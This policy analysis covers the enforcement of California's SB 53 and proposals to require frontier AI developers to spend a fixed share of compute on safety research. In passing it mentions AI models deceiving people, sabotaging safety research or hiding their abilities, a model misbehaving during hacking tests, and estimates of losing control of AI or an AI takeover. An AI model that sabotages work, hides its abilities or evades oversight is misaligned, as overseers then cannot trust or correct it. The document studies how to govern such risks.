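In February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards on models rated high for hacking risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Midas said OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex that rating but didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

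OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model both poses a high hacking risk and can work independently for long periods. The company said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report it published with the model.

There seems to be no public record of California's attorney general acting on the complaint or rejecting it. Midas can't sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalties. So whether OpenAI broke the law in February remains unresolved.

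The case partly supports liability, because Midas could cite a specific promise and OpenAI had to explain itself in public. But OpenAI wrote the promise and then offered its own interpretation of it. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Until a court decides a case, a developer has some reason to keep its commitments vague.

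A similar dispute arose after the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI's framework has a higher rating, "Critical", which requires safeguards before development can continue. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading, OpenAI's internal models appeared to have reached that rating. Nobody outside the company had the authority under SB 53 to decide whether they had. An accident may therefore be the first sign that a developer has misjudged one of its own thresholds.

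Employees are the most likely to notice problems early. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care.

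Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the argument that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Robinson wanted standards closer to those of nuclear power.

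OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had recently delayed a model's release over safety concerns (Newsradio 600 KOGO, *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken*, 2026), which is some evidence for this claim.

Robinson is only one former employee, and people who resign and write about a company's culture are usually unhappy with it. But Robinson's job was to produce the kind of documents that SB 53 now requires, and Robinson didn't complain that they were missing or false. OpenAI came second in Stelling and colleagues' ranking, so if Robinson's account is right, a company can write good safety documents and still be careless.

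### Procedures that change little

In the 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman drew on American civil rights law to argue that companies have the most freedom to decide what compliance means when a law is vague, emphasises procedure over results and is weakly enforced. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers set up equal opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, which made them look lawful whether or not they hired and promoted people more fairly. Some of the procedures helped employees, but others were mostly symbolic.

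Over time, the symbolic procedures that companies adopt can become the legal standard by which courts judge them. Edelman and colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated the existence of anti-discrimination procedures as evidence that an employer hadn't discriminated, often without asking whether the procedures worked.

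Compute-threshold laws meet Edelman's conditions fairly well. Some of their key terms, such as "appropriate" and "adequate", are vague. They require frameworks and reports more than results, and their regulators are small. American judges took decades to start deferring to employers' procedures, while the EU's Code has relied on the industry's own idea of "best practice" from the beginning. The Code's demand for "state of the art" measures partly guards against that reliance.

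Some procedures can still be useful under this theory. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that diversity training did little to bring more women and Black people into management. Making particular staff or committees responsible for diversity worked better. This is discouraging for AI companies, because Stelling and colleagues' median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic's framework described such a job in any detail.

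### The case for making companies plan

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's 2003 article, *Management-Based Regulation*, defended rules of this kind, which make companies study their own risks and write a plan for reducing them. Governments can instead tell companies which technology to use or set a result for them to achieve. They argued that requiring plans suits industries where companies differ too much for one technical rule and where regulators can't easily measure the result. Companies know their own operations best, and their managers may take a plan more seriously if they wrote it themselves.

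Frontier AI fits that description because developers use different methods, the methods change every few months, and nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. A fixed list of tests from 2024 would already be out of date.

Coglianese and Lazer also recognised that companies might write plans without taking them seriously. Planning works best when a company's interests overlap with the public's, as when a factory saves money by wasting fewer chemicals. Where those interests differ, regulators have to check that the plans are serious, which can be nearly as hard as writing the rules themselves. AI developers share the public's interest in preventing theft of their models and disasters that would ruin their companies. But they also gain from releasing a model early, while much of the harm from a rare catastrophe would fall on other people.

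### What happened when states made factories plan

The economist Lori Bennear tested this kind of law in a 2007 study, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* Fourteen American states had required manufacturing plants to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. In Massachusetts, for example, a plant had to work out where it used toxic chemicals, look for ways to use less, and get a certified planner to approve the plan, but it didn't have to carry out the plan.

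Bennear followed about 31,000 plants over time and compared changes at plants under state planning laws with changes at plants elsewhere. This controls for fixed differences between plants and for the nationwide trend towards less pollution. It can't fully rule out that the states with planning laws would have cleaned up faster anyway.

The state laws required plants only to make a plan, but they appear to have reduced toxic releases by roughly 30 percent. Plants under these laws were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution. An effect this large is hard to explain if the plans were purely symbolic, but it lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law.

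The fading has at least two plausible explanations. Plants may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out of them, which would fit Coglianese and Lazer's account. Or managers may have taken the first plan seriously and then started to copy it from year to year, as Edelman's theory would predict. An AI developer is unlikely to run out of useful improvements, because each new generation of models brings new risks to find. But if the fading came from copying old plans, a framework that a developer reviews every year could lose its value within a few model generations.

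Some of the measured improvement may also not be real. Plants reported their own releases, and only if they used more than a set amount of a chemical. In later work on Massachusetts, Bennear found that plants dropping below the reporting thresholds might account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in releases there. A plant just below a threshold can still pollute, just as a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP can still be dangerous.

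SB 53 is stronger than the Massachusetts law in one respect, because it makes large developers follow their frameworks, while Massachusetts let plants ignore their plans. But its effect on risk is harder to measure. Bennear could count pounds of chemicals, whereas no public database records how much risk each AI developer creates. Nobody would be able to tell if frameworks reduced that risk by 30 percent, or if the effect later wore off.

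### Incident reports and later rules

Singer and colleagues, in their report for the Carnegie Endowment, defend SB 53 on grounds that don't depend on it reducing risk straight away. They describe a dilemma: a government that regulates AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. They write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". (One of the writers now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another for Anthropic.)

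By this standard, SB 53 would succeed if the state learned things about AI risks from developers' reports that it wouldn't otherwise have known, if someone other than the developers could verify that information, and if legislators then wrote better rules. Continued accidents in the law's first year would not be a fair reason to call it a failure.

So far the best lessons have come from outside the law's reporting system. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in although SB 53 didn't require it to, and then asked for changes to the law. The UK AI Security Institute stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests after Mythos 5 misbehaved. In both cases people learned from an incident what to change, which supports the basic idea behind incident reporting. But a reporting law that doesn't cover such incidents relies on companies to volunteer the evidence.

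Reporting deadlines don't help with incidents that nobody notices. Anthropic discovered its January break-in seven months later, so a 15-day or 72-hour reporting period would have started only then. Regulators might learn more from a duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI has proposed, than from a shorter deadline.

Cotra's deeper objection to learning from what companies report is that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Even honest summaries from different developers may therefore not be comparable. To base rules on these summaries, California would probably have to specify some common measurements, which SB 53 doesn't do.

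Singer and colleagues accept that the law needs work. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois adopted similar laws before California had published any findings from its own. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary contains little because few incidents met the definition, legislators will at least have evidence that the definition is too narrow.

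## Proposals to require a fixed share of compute for safety

A law could make safety effort grow with scale by requiring developers to spend a fixed share of some total, such as training cost, on safety. The required spending would double whenever that total doubled. In the earlier example, compliance spending fell from 3.5 percent of the cost of a $500 million training run to 0.61 percent for a $13.5 billion one. If the law required 5 percent of training cost, the developer would owe $25 million on the smaller run and $675 million on the larger.

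No compute-threshold law requires a fixed share of compute for safety. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, but Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

Under a rule that reserves a fixed share of compute for safety, safety effort rises only in proportion to the total that the law names, so the choice of total matters about as much as the percentage. The proposals so far have used quite different totals.

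### From OpenAI's pledge to a third of research budgets

The best-known promise of this kind is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Fortune reported in 2024 that it was never clear whether the team would get 20 percent in each of the pledge's four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the final year. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying the team had sometimes struggled for compute, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. No outsider could check the accounts or enforce the pledge.

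That same month, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. The appeal included no way to check who had met it. It also differed from OpenAI's promise, which was a share of a fixed stock of compute, because a research budget covers salaries as well as chips and grows every year.

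### The AI Futures Project's 25 percent

The most detailed proposal is in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, published in August 2026. It would require frontier developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

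The proposal's main purpose is to slow AI development. Requiring a minimum share of compute for customers takes compute away from capability research while letting developers keep earning revenue. Developers would also agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, which would keep that compute from indirectly supporting capability research.

The team intends the full percentages for roughly the point when AI can automate all of software engineering, which its members forecast, at the median, for between 2027 and 2030. Until then, they recommend a pilot with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent. The minimum starts low because, at 5 percent, little harm would follow even if developers in effect spent the whole share on capabilities.

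Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion. A quarter of that is about $2.2 billion, roughly six to seven times the earlier estimate of Anthropic's safety compute for that period. The 5 percent floor would change much less. If the estimate for one week in July is typical, safety work already takes roughly 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute, so the floor would add about a percentage point. Work that Anthropic keeps private wouldn't count, but the company could partly make up for this by publishing more of its existing work, which would increase openness but not the amount of safety work.

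The AI Futures Project's 25 percent of all compute can be a larger requirement than Bengio and colleagues' third of research budgets, because the third applies only to research. If a developer uses 70 percent of its compute for research, the two are nearly the same, since a third of that is 23 percent of the total. If it uses only 30 percent for research, as it would under the 70 percent customer minimum, a third is 10 percent of the total.

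### Publication in place of a definition

Any rule that requires safety research needs a way to tell it from capability research. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could do this, because companies know far more about their own work and most projects mix the two. It proposes that auditors check only whether the developer has published the results and the code.

The publication rule gives developers less reason to spend safety compute on capability research. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would give the developer a $30 million advantage over its competitors. If competitors can read the results immediately, the developer loses most of that advantage but has still paid the $10 million. It would do better to use its safety compute for work it doesn't mind sharing. Publication would also expose any company that ran capability research under a safety label.

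Disclosure makes some safety work less useful. Researchers learn most about a frontier model by experimenting with its real code and design, which no company wants to reveal. To avoid revealing these, they might switch to older or simpler models and produce results that don't apply to the new ones. The AI Futures Project would exempt some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability advances were still disclosed.

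Each exemption brings back some of the judgement that publication was supposed to replace. More exemptions would be needed, because a developer can't safely publish everything it learns from testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, or the details of how it protects its model weights. A publication rule therefore suits research much better than evaluations or security.

Under an alternative that the AI Futures Project considers competitive with its own proposal, developers could keep their research private while auditors confirmed that it was safety research and estimated how much any capability insights were worth to the company. If those benefits were large, the regulator would adjust the minimum share of compute.

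### Audited compute disclosures

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon. But developers may not keep the records needed for this. Gan points out that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool rather than workload by workload, and that its 6 percent estimate relied on best-effort labels.

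In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed a system for keeping such accounts. A developer would log every job on its chips, including the person responsible, the chip type, the hours used, and the code or model involved. AI classifiers and human staff would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Every two weeks or so, the developer would publish the totals, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capability research. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

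Unlike the August proposal, the scheme counts any work that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. A regulator would cap capability research, so nobody would have to decide whether the remaining work was valuable for safety. In the illustration, capability work falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute. Customers' share rises to 51 percent, while non-capability research and the filters that check for misuse each rise from 4 to 11 percent.

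Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method wouldn't be robust enough if companies had a strong incentive to cheat, but that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, the method could distinguish a developer at 66 percent from one at 20 percent, but it would be too imprecise to enforce a 5 percent safety minimum, because a developer doing no safety research could appear to comply. A larger minimum would demand more of developers and be easier to audit.

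They recommend that developers start by putting the disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks, where a false disclosure would violate California law. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so they want to move the disclosures somewhere with heavier liability as soon as possible.

In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the scheme.

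How much a cap slows progress depends on how much research relies on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research compute to the power of 0.45. On that assumption, cutting research from 66 to 20 percent of compute would slow progress to 58 percent of its earlier pace if research labour stayed the same. Research labour would probably fall too, because AI does a growing share of it and needs compute to do so, so the actual slowdown could be larger.

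### Who gives up the compute

Extra compute for safety research has to come from capability research or from serving customers. Gan, an economist, models this choice for a single developer that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At that split, the developer takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Gan assumes a 75 percent probability of losing control of AI during that period.

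Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. If s is the safety share of compute, knowledge accumulates at a speed of

0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

relative to the speed at the starting split. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer learns something just from watching its models in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Tripling the safety share to 15 percent speeds up learning by only 37 percent.

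A regulator then tries to minimise the probability of catastrophe. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have received over the 18 months, and no stage of AI progress can be delayed by more than a year.

| Rule | Research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant shares, customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
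| Constant shares, research pays | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Changing shares, customers pay | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |

*Gan's results at the 11.5 percent limit. The third row applies if customers can never use more than 45 percent of the compute.*

The probability falls from 75 to 51 percent only if the safety share starts high and shrinks as AI advances, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. If customers paid, a law with a constant share would lower the probability only to about 58 percent.

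Taking compute from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers, since it also gives researchers more time. But it delays the end of the 18-month period, when capability research stops and its compute becomes available to customers. The more of that compute customers can use, the more they lose from the delay. Gan puts the break-even point at 63.5 percent of the developer's compute. If customers could use more than that after the period ends, it is better to take safety compute from them from the start, but if they could use less, capability research should contribute too.

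The cheaper source of extra safety compute also depends on how compute is divided at the start. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent, research is the cheaper source no matter how much compute customers can use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from slowing research. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below the 64 percent threshold.

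### What Gan's model assumes

Gan took the 75 percent starting probability from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example", and set the productivity of safety research to match another number from the same example, so these probabilities aren't forecasts. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead, the best customer-funded rule reduces it to 14 percent. The model's main case also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. If the danger continues, a constant rule with the same limit on lost service leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

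The model assumes that how fast researchers learn depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount. This is the most important assumption for whether safety spending must keep pace with scale. As a developer's compute grows, a constant 5 percent provides more chip-hours, but researchers in the model learn no faster. If the developer kept the amount of safety compute constant instead, they would learn more slowly as its total compute grew.

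The share of compute spent on safety may be what matters if larger models need proportionally larger experiments. But many useful experiments could need the same amount of compute whatever the size of the company's data centres, in which case a developer could let the safety share fall and still learn as much. Gan's model can't settle this because it is built on the assumption that shares matter, but it can show how a regulator might divide compute if that assumption is correct.

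One result supports fixed rules. Gan tested 13 assumptions about how safety research works and estimated how much a regulator would lose by choosing constant shares before knowing which was true. In the ten cases where safety work didn't also advance capabilities, the loss was at most 0.15 percentage points at the 11.5 percent limit. Uncertainty about how productive safety research is may therefore be a weak reason to delay a minimum share, at least if reality resembles one of those ten cases.

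### A levy on compute

A government could instead tax compute and spend the money on safety research outside the companies. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used for most AI, should fund such research. Jones raised the question at the end of a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk. The AI Futures Project's plan would similarly let developers meet the safety minimum by donating compute to safety non-profits.

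A 5 percent levy on Anthropic's compute costs would have raised about $447 million in the first half of 2026. The government would need to know only how much the company spent, which is much easier to audit than the purpose of each computing job. A tax on chip sales would be even simpler because few companies make the chips, but it would also fall on hospitals and universities unless the law exempted them.

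Required safety spending would rise in proportion to compute spending. If Epoch AI's trends hold, its elasticity with respect to FLOP would therefore be 0.78, the same as for training costs.

A levy may raise total safety spending by less than the amount collected. If Anthropic reacted to the $447 million bill by cutting its own safety work by $150 million, the levy would add only $297 million. The cut might also do disproportionate harm, because the company's own researchers can study unreleased models that outsiders often can't access. Outsiders also can't install a developer's filters or guard its weights. A levy is therefore a reasonable way to pay for research and independent evaluators, but the other safety work still needs rules for developers themselves.

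### The surcharge on large banks

Banking regulators already set a requirement that rises with a bank's size. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the biggest international banks have had to fund more of their business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores each bank on its size, its links to other banks, its complexity and other measures of how much damage its failure would do. The score places the bank in a band, and the extra shareholders' money required rises from 1 percent of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are) in the lowest band to 3.5 percent in the highest.

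A bank with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets and a score of 200 falls in the 1 percent band and needs $5 billion of additional capital. If it doubles all its activities, its score rises to about 400, where the surcharge is 2 percent, and it needs $20 billion on assets of $1 trillion. The requirement quadruples, an elasticity of 2, whereas under a fixed share it would only double. If larger AI models are disproportionately dangerous, as supporters of compute thresholds often argue, a share that rises with scale would fit that argument better than a constant one.

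The Federal Reserve also had a principle for choosing the percentages. A bank whose failure would do twice as much damage as another's should be half as likely to fail, so that the expected damage is the same. Regulators could use decades of data on bank losses to estimate how much capital this requires. No such data exist for AI, and nobody knows how much a given amount of safety compute reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

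Banks have lowered their scores by cutting back at the end of the year, because most of the measures use year-end figures. In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at that time, especially the banks with more to gain. In *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) found that American banks lowered their scores mainly by reducing their holdings of derivatives in the fourth quarter. The banks avoided part of the surcharge without being smaller for most of the year.

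Bank regulators have proposed two fixes. In 2023, the Federal Reserve suggested replacing year-end figures with averages over the year, which the Basel Committee also proposed in 2024. The Federal Reserve also suggested narrower bands, so that a bank just over a line would owe an additional 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. An AI law could include both from the start. A developer could easily raise a safety share measured in a single week, as Anthropic's was, by rescheduling work, while Dean and Larsen's fortnightly reports would cover all the compute used between one report and the next.

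A safety compute minimum depends more on the good faith of the company it binds than a bank capital requirement does. A dollar of shareholders' money absorbs a dollar of losses even if the bank's managers don't believe in the rule, but a developer that resents its safety minimum can meet it with experiments that teach little.

### Rules based on capability or risk

A minimum share applies equally to careful and reckless developers. The AI Futures Project would ideally replace it with a limit on risk. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the probability that a company's work over the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month.

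Such a ceiling would reward choices that don't count towards a compute share because they need no extra safety compute. For example, a company might switch to an AI design that is ten times less efficient but easier to understand, or shut down a model that it catches sabotaging its work. But the result depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them to change it, and a hostile government could abuse it. METR didn't attempt numerical estimates of this kind in its recent reviews, so the method is far from ready.

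The AI Futures Project also thinks a constant share would slow progress mostly too early. It wants the extra time later, when AI is more dangerous but can also help with safety research. Gan recommends spending more on safety early. They disagree largely about how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves. Gan's main case assumes that the productivity of safety research stays the same. Gan calculates that increasing safety compute relative to customer service could make sense only if this productivity more than tripled over the 18 months. Such a rise seems plausible given how quickly AI is taking over research.

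Lawmakers could also use thresholds to trigger a shift in resources. IFP, a think tank, proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Incentives would push a company that crossed one to move compute and staff into serving customers or making automated research safer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discusses a trigger based on a company's annual spending on AI research or compute. This would work well with a minimum safety share, because the same audited total could determine which companies are covered and how much they must devote to safety.

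### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, none of which sets a fixed share of compute for safety.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the five principles. Developers would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and the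 final principle would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The last principle comes closest to linking safety with scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as a set of capability thresholds that would block models lacking matching gains in safety and security. Because the requirement is based on results, a developer could meet it with little spending if it found a cheap way to make its models safe, but would have to stop if it failed, however much it had spent.

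The speed limit could be a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety and security researchers can use the model during the wait. If a developer finished a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8 percent of the time between models, and a 90-day wait about half. With a new model every three months, those fractions would double. A fixed waiting period therefore becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up.

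Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. This increases safety effort, but it could have little effect on the share of compute used for safety, because people working on security don't need many chips.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

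### Relabelling, waste and spillover

The most obvious objection to a minimum share is that developers will relabel existing work as safety research. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in counting compute already create loopholes in laws that use thresholds. A minimum share would have more loopholes, because the regulator has to classify the compute as well as count it. Publication and a broad definition of capability work both make relabelling harder, but they have the drawbacks already described.

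Casper and colleagues also want accounting rules that don't discourage developers from reducing risk. A careless definition of safety research could discourage them. Suppose the law requires 25 percent of all compute to go to safety research and doesn't count monitoring as research. A developer that adds $100 million of monitoring must then spend another $25 million on research, which gives it a reason to monitor less.

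Developers might also run out of good uses for the compute. If Anthropic had 1,000 safety researchers (an invented number), each would have had to use $2.2 million of compute in six months to reach the AI Futures Project's 25 percent. Some projects could use that much, and AI agents can now run many experiments on their own. Still, in Gan's formula, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent speeds up learning by only 62 percent. This is a good argument for starting near 5 percent and raising the minimum only if the published work is useful, but a weaker argument against having a minimum at all.

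Safety research that also makes models more capable is a harder problem, because it can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25 percent of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on them directly, doubling the 5 percent it allows for capabilities. In Gan's tests, this spillover was also the main reason a fixed rule went wrong. With spillover, and with customers able to use all the freed compute, the rule's result was up to 5.9 percentage points worse than an informed regulator could have achieved. Auditors could therefore do more good by measuring spillover than by enforcing the exact percentage.

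### Foreign competition

Requiring a minimum share in one country could help developers elsewhere catch up. How much it helps them depends on whether the compute is taken from customers or from research. In Gan's model, taking it from customers doesn't delay any advance in capabilities, so it doesn't help a foreign competitor catch up. But the model assumes that the developer's compute grows at the same rate regardless of its revenue. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026, so taking 10 percentage points from them would remove more than a third of the compute that earns its revenue and leave it less money for chips. A developer like that would probably have to take most of the compute from research, which would slow its progress.

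The AI Futures Project, which wants progress to slow, estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months in raw capabilities. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. It also argues that a slower pace could protect the lead if companies used the time to improve their security, since the US would lose its lead if its models were stolen. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips and crack down on distillation.

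These arguments support a temporary slowdown of perhaps a year, but not a permanent 25 percent minimum in the US alone, because China would eventually catch up, and the AI Futures Project itself expects the US to speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. Publishing the results makes the problem somewhat worse, because Chinese developers could read them too. The objection is much weaker against a minimum near 5 percent, since a company that already uses about 4 percent of its compute for safety wouldn't lose much of its lead.
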